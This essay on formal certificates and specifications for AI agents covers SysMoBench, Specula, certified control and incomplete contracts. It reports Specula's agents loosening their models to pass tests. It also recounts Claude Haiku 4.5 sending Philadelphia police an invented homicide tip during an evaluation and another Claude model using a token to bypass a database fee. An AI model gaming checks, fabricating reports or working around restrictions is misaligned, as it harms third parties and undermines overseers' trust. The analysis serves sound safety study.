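The two inequalities need different kinds of evidence. The second, *u* ≤ *r*, depends mostly on the company's own software. The software must record each reservation before sending the instruction, never remove or lower an entry, and use the same identifier when it retries, so that the provider doesn't treat the retry as a new payment. Programmers can prove that the code does this. Somebody also has to check passwords and permissions to confirm that no other program or employee can issue instructions on the account.

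The first inequality, *a* ≤ *u*, depends on the provider. The company can't prove it, but it can read the terms of service, try to charge a test card beyond its limit, and compare every statement with the ledger. It can also get the provider to accept liability for any excess, which would cover the loss but wouldn't make a failure less likely.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests listing all such conditions and marking how the parties deal with each: by proving it, making a named party responsible for it, reducing the risk through a measure such as monitoring, or agreeing to accept the risk. If the provider changes its fees in March, the company can then see which of its guarantees depended on the old ones. Without the list, the checker would go on accepting plans in April based on the old fees.

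### How well AI systems build models

Until recently, writing the models was slow work for specialists. AI systems could greatly reduce that work. The best evidence on how well they write models comes from software, where researchers can run the real system and compare it with the model.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on eleven pieces of real software. They range from small ones, such as a spinlock, which makes one thread of a program wait while another uses a shared resource, to large ones, such as the part of the Etcd database that implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of a log identical on several servers. The AI system reads the code and writes a model of it in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of variables and the actions that change them.

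The benchmark then scores the model in four stages:

1. **Syntax.** Is it valid TLA+?
2. **Runtime.** Can a model checker run it without errors?
3. **Conformance.** The researchers record what the real software does and test whether the model allows the same steps. The score is the share of the software's actions that match.
4. **Invariants.** Does the model keep the rules that the system should keep, such as never letting two threads hold the lock at once?

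In 2025 the strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4, did very differently on small and large systems when it worked directly from the code:

| Stage | Spinlock (213 lines of code) | Etcd's Raft (2,159 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 100% | 100% |
| Runtime | 100% | 25% |
| Conformance | 100% | 8% |
| Invariants | 100% | 69% |

The last two figures for Raft show that the model kept more than two thirds of the rules but matched almost none of the software's behaviour. The owner of the database would learn almost nothing from a proof about such a model, even if the proof were correct.

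*Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026), written by the benchmark team for SIGOPS, a professional society of operating-systems researchers, reports the results of a later run on newer models. Leading models now scored close to 100 per cent on syntax, but averaged only about 46 per cent on conformance and 41 per cent on invariants. When the team had asked Claude to model Etcd, it produced a polished model that was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper, describing the textbook method instead of Etcd's actual program.

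SIGOPS distinguishes models that include states the real system never reaches from models that leave out states it does reach. Missing states are the dangerous error for a certificate because the certificate doesn't cover them, whereas extra states only cause unnecessary rejections.

One example comes from ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers and has them elect a leader. When a server receives a message from a later election round than its own, it first moves to that round and then processes the message. Claude Sonnet's model of this process combined the two steps into one condition that blocked any message from a later round, so it left out behavior that occurs in every election.

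The two kinds of error can overlap. When a ZooKeeper server changes its vote, the new vote replaces the old one, but the AI's model kept both. SIGOPS counts this as an extra state. The model also left out the real outcome, in which only the new vote remains, so it failed coverage as well.

The benchmark can compare a model only with recorded behaviour. In one run, the recordings contained no examples of a particular locking action, so the test could not assess it. A blog review, also called *SysMoBench* (2026), points out that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on the same problem, getting servers to agree or elect a leader. Scores on these might not carry over to a payment service, which has far fewer published textbook models to copy but is often simpler.

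### Models that improve by being tested

The averages are for language models that get little help. The same team has since built Specula, a system in which AI agents write a TLA+ model, compare it with recordings of the real software, and repair it until the two match. According to SIGOPS, Specula gets perfect scores for conformance and invariants on the benchmark's current tasks.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) applied Specula to 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB and Etcd, and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. By the time of the paper, they had reported 89 bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. A complete run took about 1.5 to 10 hours, whereas the team's earlier hand-written models of this kind took months.

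An agent that has to make a model agree with recordings can cheat by making the model too permissive. If a model lets a server vote for any candidate, it will match every recorded election, but it will also allow elections that break the rules. In another case, a server was supposed to overwrite part of its log only when new entries conflicted with the old ones, but the agent let the model overwrite the log every time. The recordings still matched, but in the model a delayed message could now delete an entry that the servers had already agreed on.

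Specula guards against this by testing the model in two ways. It checks the model against the recordings to see whether the model allows what the software does, and it uses a model checker to look for states that break the system's basic rules. The overwriting error passed the first test but failed the second. If an agent makes the opposite mistake and removes a real bug from the model, the recordings should expose the mistake if they include the buggy behaviour. When the model checker finds a violation, the agents try to reproduce it in the real program, and the team counts it as a bug only if they succeed.

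These results are much better than 46 per cent, and they make it hard to argue that AI can't model complicated software. But errors in the model matter less for finding bugs than for issuing certificates. If Specula's model leaves out some behaviour, a bug goes unfound, as it would have without Specula, and reproducing each violation filters out false alarms. A certificate is issued when no violation is found, so there is nothing to reproduce. If the model leaves out the behaviour that breaks the rule, the company gets a valid certificate and no warning.

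### Turning written plans into models

Plans written in ordinary language raise a related difficulty. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. Each problem describes a situation, the rules for each action, a goal and a proposed plan. The task is to decide whether the plan works.

A language model, with one worked example to guide it, translated each problem for a model checker called NuSMV. It turned every fact into a yes-or-no variable and every action into a change that could happen only if its preconditions held. A further variable kept track of the stage the plan had reached. The goal became the formula F(*goal*), which means that the goal eventually becomes true. NuSMV then gave the verdict. For comparison, the researchers also asked the language models to judge the plans directly:

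| Method | Accuracy | Share with no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation and model checker | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, translation and model checker | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 80.4% | 0% |

The accuracy figures leave out plans that got no verdict because NuSMV couldn't process their translation. If we count them as failures, GPT-5's accuracy with the model checker falls to about 89 per cent. Judging the plans directly, without the model checker, was more accurate and took a third of the time.

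Ramani and colleagues nevertheless prefer formal verification, because a direct judgement offers no guarantee. But their own figures show that the guarantee means little when the translation is unreliable. Of the plans that passed the model checker with GPT-5's translations, roughly one in 180 was in fact invalid. If NuSMV worked correctly, all of these errors came from the translation. Some of GPT-5's translations also passed although they didn't fully reflect what the plan was meant to do.

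Formal models can still be useful, because people can inspect, correct and reuse them. A company that makes thousands of payments could have an expert review one payment model and then use it every time. The study tested a less favourable arrangement, in which an AI wrote a new model for each plan. PlanBench problems are also short and self-contained, so a strong language model can consider the whole problem at once, and translating it only adds opportunities for error.

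PlanBench also supplies the rules of its small worlds in writing, so GPT-5 had to reproduce those rules but didn't have to find out whether they accurately described anything real.

### Making the controller show its evidence

Another way to deal with an unreliable model is to rely less on a model. Certified control, the scheme for self-driving cars from Jackson and colleagues, does this by having a small monitor check the sensor readings that the main controller attaches to each action.

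A monitor could instead interpret the sensor data independently, but that is the hardest part of driving. LiDAR sensors, for example, send out laser pulses and measure where they bounce back. In snow, many pulses bounce off snowflakes. A monitor that brakes for every nearby reflection would stop the car constantly, while one that ignores a small share of them could miss a motorcycle. A monitor that could tell snowflakes from obstacles would be too complicated to verify.

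In certified control, the main controller does the clever part. It removes the points that look like snow, using any method it likes, and puts the remaining points into the certificate. Each of these points is physical evidence that the line from the sensor to that point is clear. The certificate also contains the edges of the lane, the car's stopping distance and the largest gaps allowed between points. The points are arranged in horizontal rows, and the monitor makes three checks:

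- **Distance.** No point is closer than the stopping distance.
- **Spread.** The rows reach from one side of the lane to the other, and from the bottom to the top of the space that the car needs.
- **Density.** The gaps between neighbouring points and between neighbouring rows are small enough, and each point lies close to the height of its row.

The density check stops the controller from hiding an obstacle. If the controller removes the points that came from a fallen branch, it leaves a hole in the data, and the monitor rejects the certificate. The monitor doesn't need to tell snow from branches, because it only checks whether too many points are missing.

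Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with scraps of paper for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor let the car continue through the paper. When the researchers altered the controller so that it wrongly removed the cables, the monitor blocked the action. The monitor was 32 lines long, short enough to prove correct by hand, while the controller's code came to 2,162 lines. Two software libraries account for nearly all of the difference, and the part that builds the certificate is only 98 lines, but with the monitor in place, nobody has to trust the libraries.

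The checks are meant to guarantee that the space ahead contains no obstacle above a certain size. Suppose neighbouring points in a row may be 20 centimetres apart, neighbouring rows 25 centimetres apart, and each point up to 5 centimetres above or below its row. According to the paper, the monitor then rules out any obstacle more than 20 centimetres wide and 25 + 5 = 30 centimetres tall. But if all the points in one row are 5 centimetres too high and those in the row below are 5 centimetres too low, the gap is 35 centimetres. By the paper's own rules, the deviation should count twice, which is a small and easy correction. The researchers had a computer check the main lemma, but only for points on a single line, where this problem doesn't arise. The error was in the claim about the road, not in the monitor's code, which shows where to look for mistakes in such a system.

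The guarantee also depends on several assumptions about the car and its surroundings:

- The readings are genuine. The design has the sensor sign them so that the controller can't invent any, but the experiment left this out. Timing tests suggest that it is practical, because signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with the fastest method.
- The stopping distance is right. The model car couldn't measure its speed accurately, so the researchers assumed that it was always travelling at full speed, which is the cautious choice. A slippery road would still make the figure too short.
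- The lane is where the certificate puts it. This needs separate evidence from a camera.
- Dangerous obstacles are both wide and tall enough to be caught. A thin pole could fit between the points.

The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, so the car may brake for the bag. Braking for a bag is inconvenient, but it errs on the safe side, unlike missing the pole.

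This list is much shorter than a model of everything that might appear on a road, and an engineer can test each item on it separately. The purchasing agent could similarly attach a statement signed by the bank instead of reporting its own running total, and the unmodelled fee would show up after the first payment. The agent would still have to rely on the bank, and the statement would be evidence only of the balance when the bank signed it.

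### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from payments and cars to the most capable AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such a system should have three parts around it:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a **safety specification**, which defines which effects are acceptable
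- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

These parts match the action model, the specification and the certificate used for the purchasing agent, but on a much larger scale. The world model has to predict effects on everything the specification mentions, which could include people's health or the stability of an electricity grid. Because these predictions are uncertain, the proof may establish only that the probability of harm is below some limit. The proposal allows world models ranging in quality from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

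In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to decide which actions of other AI systems are safe enough to carry out. It aimed first at particular uses, such as running energy networks.

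Andrew Dickson set out the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He accepts that proofs about models can be rigorous, but argues that the dangers people worry about most involve biology, human behaviour and whole societies, and that nobody has models of these accurate enough to support a guarantee. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would have to predict what it does inside a human body. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get.

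One reply is that a model only has to be cautious, not accurate. The coverage formula supports this, because it lets the model include any number of things that never happen. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of an agent running computing jobs in the cloud. Nobody can predict the bill exactly, but there is a limit on how fast it can grow. If the jobs cost at most 2 euros a minute and take up to five minutes to stop, the company is safe as long as it always keeps 10 euros in reserve.

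This works because the cloud provider's prices limit the possible damage. Caution can make up for not knowing a quantity only if it has a known limit, and nobody knows one for the damage an AI could do by giving political advice to millions of people. A model cautious enough to cover every possible reaction would have to include disasters, and the verifier would then reject everything the AI tried to say.

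A more modest reply is to leave such cases aside and concentrate on narrow domains, such as payments, bookings, file permissions and vehicle braking. These have few relevant variables, and people have often designed the surrounding systems to behave predictably. A single-use card with a fixed limit, for example, is predictable because a payment provider built it that way. Dickson's objection is weak in these domains, and the designs described so far are evidence that useful guarantees are possible. But this reply gives up much of the original ambition, because the proposal was not mainly about AIs that only make certified payments.

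The most ambitious reply is that AI will build the models that people can't. Specula makes this more plausible than it was in 2024, but its success depended on agents being able to read the complete source code, run the program as often as they liked, and reproduce any suspected fault within hours. An economy has no source code to read, and nobody can rerun an epidemic to see whether a model left something out.

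The AI that builds the model may also not be trustworthy. Specula's agents loosened their models to pass a test, even though they had no stake in the result. An AI whose actions depended on the model would have a stronger reason to build one in which those actions look safe. A separate system could build the model instead, and people could test it on data that the builder has never seen. Such tests can catch a model that is wrong about ordinary events. They are much less useful for the rare disasters that the guarantee is supposed to prevent, because those hardly appear in any data.

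## Constraints that nobody wrote down

A perfect model of the world doesn't help if the company has left a constraint out of the specification. Suppose supplier A sends an invoice for a 400-euro desk and then, two weeks later, a reminder with a new invoice number. The agent takes the reminder for a second bill and plans three payments:

| Action | Total spent | Spent ≤ 1,000? | Supplier approved? |
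|---|---|---|---|
| Pay A 400 euros | 400 | Yes | Yes |
| Pay A 400 euros for the same desk | 800 | Yes | Yes |
| Pay C 200 euros | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The checker correctly accepts this plan under its rules. The bank charges no hidden fees, and the ledger matches the account to the cent. But the company loses 400 euros by paying for the same goods twice, which no written rule forbids.

### Adequacy

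This specification fails the condition of **adequacy**: every world that a compliant state describes must also be safe in the sense people intended. As before, let ρ(*w*, *s*) mean that state *s* is a valid description of world *w*, and *C*(*s*) that *s* keeps the constraints. Let Safe(*w*) mean that *w* is safe. Adequacy requires, for every world and state:

ρ(*w*, *s*) ∧ *C*(*s*) ⇒ Safe(*w*)

Adequacy is the last step in the argument for a certificate. The accepted proofs and coverage keep *C*(*s*) true, fidelity keeps ρ(*w*, *s*) true, and Safe(*w*) then follows by adequacy. A single counterexample refutes adequacy, and the desk that the company paid for twice is one.

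Nobody can prove that the constraints are adequate unless "safe" has a written definition. Suppose the company defines a safe world as one in which it has spent at most 1,000 euros, has paid only approved suppliers, and has never paid more for an order than the agreed price. The old constraints don't imply the third part. To repair them, the company can record which order each payment belongs to and require that *paid*(*o*) ≤ *price*(*o*) for every order *o*. The second payment for the desk would bring *paid* to 800 euros against a price of 400, so the checker would reject it. If the recorded orders are right, the proof of adequacy takes only a few lines.

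Accountants use a similar control called three-way matching, in which they compare each invoice with the order and the delivery note. A rule against paying the same invoice number twice would have been simpler, but it would have missed the reminder.

Nobody can prove in the same way that the definition of "safe" is the right one. It may omit cases such as the desk arriving broken, or the payments emptying the account the day before wages are due. The company can add both cases, but a proof that the longer definition is complete would need another definition to compare it with. At some point a person has to accept the definition without such a proof. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the parties do this when they sign, agreeing that the clauses and the chosen experts express the protection they want. This makes it clear who accepted the definition, but both parties can overlook the same thing.

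### Clauses that hold separately

A missing constraint is especially easy to overlook when it connects two clauses. A family asks an agent for a flight to San José costing at most 600 euros and a hotel in San José rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent books a flight to San José in Costa Rica and a hotel in San José, California. Each booking satisfies its clause, but the specification never required the hotel to be near the airport.

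The example contract in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* has a gap of this kind. It requires a booking for each of the three nights, a granted visa, and a total within 2,000 euros. Its formulas allow the agent to book the three nights in three different countries, or to pay for two hotels on the same night. The contract is a short illustration, and a travel company would presumably write a longer one, but the number of possible mismatches grows quickly with the number of bookings. Ten bookings form 45 pairs that might conflict, and a reviewer who reads the clauses one at a time may never think about any of them.

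Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi accept that enforcing a contract's clauses can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms, but point out that many contracts concern the same few operations, such as payments, bookings and access to documents, so people can start from reviewed templates. Templates are a good way to close common gaps. Once one family has ended up with a hotel in the wrong country, the template can require the hotel's country to match the destination for everyone else. Templates are less useful for a task that nobody has delegated before.

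### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 an AI agent did something harmful that its written limits didn't cover. Anthropic disclosed the case that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company didn't intend.

Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". According to Anthropic's description of the instructions, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude was not allowed to open or log in to an account, give out personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

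On one of the pages, the Philadelphia Police Department asked the public for information about an unsolved murder. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude submitted the form on that page, leaving the name and contact fields empty. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page didn't describe the killer.

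The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that the company began reviewing old transcripts in July, but started with cybersecurity tests and only later turned to tests in which internet access was intentional. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

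Anthropic thinks Claude was probably producing example content for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. It describes most of the disclosed cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That description fits some of the other cases better, such as one in which Claude used an access token to query a state database without paying the fee. In Philadelphia, Claude had no restriction to work around, because nobody had told it not to submit the form.

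Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) credits the tip's limited impact to the police department's spam filter and review rules rather than to anything on Anthropic's side. Rijo notes that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, so it is also hard to tell how common such cases are.

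No formal certificate played any part in this. The limits were instructions in ordinary language, and no checker enforced them. But suppose Anthropic had turned the same five instructions into constraints and required a certificate before each action:

| Instruction | What Claude did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never log in | Used a public form | Kept |
| Never create accounts | Created none | Kept |
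| Never enter personal data | Left the name and contact fields blank | Kept |
| Never make purchases | Bought nothing | Kept |
| Never submit anything destructive | Submitted an invented sighting | Depends on the definition of "destructive" |

A programmer asked to define "destructive" for a web agent would probably think of deleting or overwriting data. The tip isn't destructive by that definition, so Claude could have supplied a valid certificate covering all five instructions. The police would still have received the same tip, and anyone at Anthropic who checked the certificate would have had a reason not to worry.

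A certificate might still have helped indirectly. The checker can't evaluate "destructive" until somebody defines it, and whoever wrote the definition might have asked about false statements, or about forms in general, and noticed the gap before the test began. How people turn such words into formal conditions, and what meaning is lost when they do, is a separate problem.

In a related test, Anthropic did give Claude the relevant rule, to fill in forms but stop before the final step. Novaknown quotes the company as saying that Claude "several times" submitted the form by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. The written rule was adequate, but Claude misunderstood how the website worked, so better rules would not have prevented the mistake. This differs from the murder tip, which a better understanding of the website would not have stopped.

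### Why search makes omissions worse

An agent that chose at random among the plans that pass its checks would seldom do much harm because of a missing constraint. If one passing plan in 1,000 causes some damage that no constraint mentions, the agent would cause that damage 0.1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the damaging plans are also the cheapest, perhaps because they use suppliers that skip safety tests. If the agent looks at 1,000 passing plans and takes the cheapest, it will pick a damaging plan whenever there is at least one among them. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the agent looks at 10,000 plans, the chance is above 99.99 per cent. The risk rises only because the agent examines more plans, since the checker and the constraints stay the same.

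The gaps an agent finds depend on its goal. An agent that minimises spending has no reason to pay for a desk twice, but one judged by how quickly it clears unpaid invoices might do so every time.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes, and a person wants more of each. Every attribute has a lowest possible value and uses some of the limited resources. The agent receives an objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and improves that objective for as long as it can.

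If this process settles at a final state, every attribute that the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would increase the objective, so the process had not settled.

For example, suppose a company has 900 euros to spend on equipment and would prefer to spend 300 euros each on quantity, durability and after-sales support. If the agent's objective mentions only quantity and durability, and treats them equally, the agent will spend 450 euros on each and nothing on support.

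The size of the loss depends on how the company values the three amounts. If its satisfaction is the sum of their square roots, satisfaction falls from about 52 to 42, a loss of 18 per cent. If it is their product, because equipment without support is useless to this company, satisfaction falls to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, reducing any attribute to its minimum must be ruinous however good the others are.

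The theorem assumes that the omitted attribute competes with the others for resources, but some attributes don't. A correct delivery address takes no extra resources and helps the goods arrive, so an agent has no reason to get it wrong, even if nobody mentions it. Real agents also stop searching long before they reach the best possible plan. Both points make the result less alarming for a small purchasing task, but the second is a weak reassurance because each new generation of agents searches better.

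Certificates change the result only for attributes that somebody has listed. If the specification requires at least 200 euros of support, the agent can't certify a plan with less, and it will probably spend exactly 200. It will still minimize any attribute that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints.

### Why people manage with incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares the objectives people give to AI systems with the contracts that economists study. Contracts always have gaps too, because the parties can't foresee every situation, writing more terms takes time and money, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter.

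Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a well-known example from AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The robot loses no reward for breaking a vase in its path, so it knocks the vase over. A person hired to carry boxes would walk round the vase, even though the employment contract doesn't mention it. Law, custom and the worker's sense of what the employer would want supply the missing terms, and a court can read some of them into the contract afterwards. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to fill gaps as people do.

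This argument is awkward for certificates because a checker tests a plan only against the written terms. That makes the checker reliable, but it also means that it won't reject a plan for breaking a vase that nobody mentioned. An agent might avoid the vase without being told. Language models have learned a lot about human customs from their training text, and most would answer, if asked, that nobody should send the police an invented sighting. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent one anyway. This case shows that a company can't rely on a model to follow unwritten constraints as it relies on a proof, though one case doesn't show that models are generally bad at following them.

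### Forbidding whatever nobody has allowed

The company can list what the agent may do and forbid everything else, which is called default denial. An omission from the list then blocks useful work instead of allowing harm. Default denial is easy to check when the model lists the facts that each action changes. The checker confirms that *E* ⊆ *A*, where *E* is the set of facts that the plan changes and *A* is the set that the agent may change.

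In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the agent can act only through the contract's tools, and because of how those tools are designed, the contract's author doesn't have to think of every way to leak a passport. Every tool that can send the passport records the recipient, and the agent never receives the passport's contents, so it can't copy them into an email.

A certificate under default denial can establish that the plan changes nothing *in the model* outside the permitted list. If the model describes submitting a web form as "the browser shows a new page", the effect on a police department's records doesn't appear in *E*, and the check passes. For the Philadelphia test, it would have been safer to permit only two actions, reading pages and typing into fields, than to list permitted effects.

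Permissions can also be too broad. The purchasing agent's permission to pay approved suppliers covers a second payment for the same desk. Default denial can't stop the second payment unless the permission is narrower, such as "pay each order once".

The drawback is lost work, as Anthropic's response to its own incidents shows. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. An agent with no connection can't send a false tip, but evaluators also can't test how well it handles real websites.

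### Limiting side effects

A milder rule lets the agent change things that nobody listed, but only slightly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a strict version in which the agent leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the objective also ranks the mentioned attributes as the person would, any improvement in the objective makes the person better off. In the equipment example, if the company already had 100 euros' worth of support, the agent couldn't take it away to buy more equipment.

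The agent has to keep constant attributes that nobody thought to list, so researchers have looked for general measures of impact that don't need a list. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) describes a method that penalises an agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Breaking a vase makes any goal that needs the vase intact unreachable, so the penalty discourages it even if the main objective ignores vases.

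Their method trains an agent and doesn't certify a plan, but a certificate could state a limit on a measure of this kind, such as "the plan's impact score is at most 5". The proof would be sound, but its value would depend on how well the score reflects what people care about. Both examples in this section are hard for such a score. The second payment for the desk has the same kind of effect as the first, which the company wanted. The false tip added only a few lines to a database, which is a tiny change by most measures. The harm lay in what those lines could have led the police to do.

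### Asking the user

The agent could also ask the user about whatever the specification leaves open. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of the world into those the user has said the agent may change, those the user has said it must not change, and those the user hasn't mentioned. Until it learns more, the agent assumes it must not change the unmentioned features.

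This would block many useful plans, so the agent may ask a limited number of questions. It first works out which unmentioned features would make a better plan possible, and considers asking only about those. It then chooses the set of questions that minimizes its maximum regret, which is the most by which a different set could have turned out better.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a plan that costs 950 euros and can ask one question. Accepting a later delivery date would save 120 euros, reconditioned parts would save 80, and plain packaging would save 10. If the agent asks about the delivery date, the worst case is that the company refuses but would have agreed to reconditioned parts, a regret of 80 euros. If it asks about either of the others, the worst case is a regret of 120 euros, so it asks about the delivery date.

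The resulting certificate can establish that the plan changes only features the user has allowed, and it can list the user's answers among its assumptions. This is a stronger statement than "the plan breaks no rule", because the company has considered each permitted change. However, the user has to spend time answering questions, and the plan stays cautious about everything the agent didn't have room to ask about.

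The method depends on the features in the model. If the state doesn't record which order each invoice belongs to, the agent can't ask whether two invoices are for the same desk. A user can also give an answer that is too general. For example, someone at Anthropic who agreed that Claude could submit forms might have been thinking only of search boxes.

### Using several specifications

Different people forget different things, so a company could have its purchasing department, its auditor and an outside lawyer each write a specification, and certify only plans that satisfy all of them. If any one specification is adequate, the combination is too, and the company doesn't have to know which one. The combination can be adequate even when no single specification is, because the auditor may remember to prohibit double payments while the lawyer remembers to prohibit sanctions violations.

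Suppose five authors each have a 20 per cent chance of forgetting double payments. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five forget is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five start from the same template, or ask the same language model for a draft, the chance could stay close to 20 per cent. Requiring plans to pass all five specifications also means rejecting more good plans. If each specification wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good plans, and these mistakes are also independent, the five together reject 41 per cent.

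A computer can also generate the candidates. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treated a designer's written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Many other objectives would have fitted those situations equally well. In one simulation, the designer had planned for grass and dirt, but the robot met lava. The candidate objectives scored lava differently, so the robot went around it. This works for something visibly new, but the reminder from supplier A looked like an ordinary invoice, so it would have satisfied every candidate based on ordinary invoices.

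When there are several candidate specifications, a certificate can establish that the plan satisfies all of them, but not that any of them is adequate.

### Sending unclear cases to a person

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody has to decide what happens. Economists call this authority a residual right of control, and much of their work on incomplete contracts concerns who should hold it. A company can keep that right for itself by requiring the agent to refer unclear cases to an employee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support this kind of involvement with a model in which a person can get better results by updating the agent's objective over time than by fixing it at the start. For example, a manager who saw spending on support fall towards zero could add support to the objective before the spending stopped.

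Someone has to define what counts as unclear. A useful trigger can be much cruder than a constraint, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve and doesn't block the payment for good. "Same supplier and same amount within 30 days" would be a poor constraint, because companies often place the same order twice. It works well as a trigger, and would have caught the second payment for the desk.

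Too many triggers for human review defeat its purpose. If the agent proposes 500 plans a day and the software refers 5 per cent of them to an employee who spends four minutes on each, the reviews take 100 minutes. At 40 per cent, they would take more than 13 hours, and the employee would soon be approving plans without reading them.

The certificate can then establish that the plan keeps the written constraints and that either no trigger applied or a named person approved it. The approval is a signed statement, not a proof, and its value depends on how carefully the person reviewed the plan. The Philadelphia test also lacked a rule that a person must see any form addressed to a public authority. That rule would have been enough if the software could tell whom a form was addressed to.

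## Turning a person's wishes into checkable constraints

Even when people remember every constraint they care about, the formula the checker receives may not match what they asked for. The checker can't detect the difference because it isn't given the original sentence. Language models now do much of this translation from ordinary language into formal statements, which researchers call autoformalisation.

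### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the company adds a rule for its purchasing agent: "A manager must approve every payment over 300 euros before the agent makes it." A reasonable translation is:

∀*p*: *amount*(*p*) > 300 ⇒ ∃*m*: *manager*(*m*) ∧ *approved*(*m*, *p*)

In words, for every payment *p* over 300 euros, there is a manager *m* who approved *p* before the agent made it. In the original plan, the payments of 400 and 350 euros need approval and the payment of 200 euros doesn't.

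The translator has to settle several questions that the sentence leaves open. Does the 300 euros include tax? May a manager approve her own purchase? Do two payments of 200 euros for the same order count as one payment of 400? Two careful people could answer these questions differently without either being wrong.

Other differences are plain errors:

| Error | What the formula now requires | Effect |
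|---|---|---|
| Weak condition | If a payment is over 300 euros, a manager has approved some payment | One old approval covers everything |
| Changed type | The same rule, but with amounts cut to whole euros | A payment of 300.60 euros needs no approval |
| Impossible premise | Approval for payments labelled "large", a label the software never uses | Nothing needs approval |
| Missing assumption | Approval for every payment | Blocks C's 200 euros until a manager approves it |
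| "And" instead of "if" | Every payment is over 300 euros and has approval | Blocks C's 200 euros even with approval |
| Swapped order | One manager has approved all the payments over 300 euros | Blocks plans that two managers approved between them |

A formula that is too strict blocks good plans, so people will soon complain. Loose formulas are more dangerous because they let bad plans pass, and nobody has a reason to check them. Omitting a condition can make a rule too loose. If "the agent may pay an invoice if the goods have arrived" loses its second half, the agent may pay any invoice.

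In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) sort 94 per cent of the errors that people labelled in a pilot study into four kinds: swapped order, missing assumptions, overly general conclusions and changed types. Human experts make such mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found "and" in place of "if" in 15 of 161 specifications that people had written as reference answers for a benchmark.

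### How a false claim becomes provable

An impossible premise does the most damage, because it makes every conclusion provable. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a piece of mathematical reasoning assumes that 3^*x* = 5 and wrongly concludes that 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct value is 3² × 3^*x* = 9 × 5 = 45.

The assumption that 3^*x* = 5 is fine if *x* can be any real number, since *x* ≈ 1.465 satisfies it. But Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, declared *x* to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, never 5. The translated statement is "for every natural number *x*, if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51". A counterexample would have to satisfy the premise and break the conclusion. Since no natural number satisfies the premise, the statement is true, and Lean correctly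 accepts a proof of it. Lean would also accept a proof with any other number in place of 51. When Kimina translated the correct version, with 45, it made *x* a real number.

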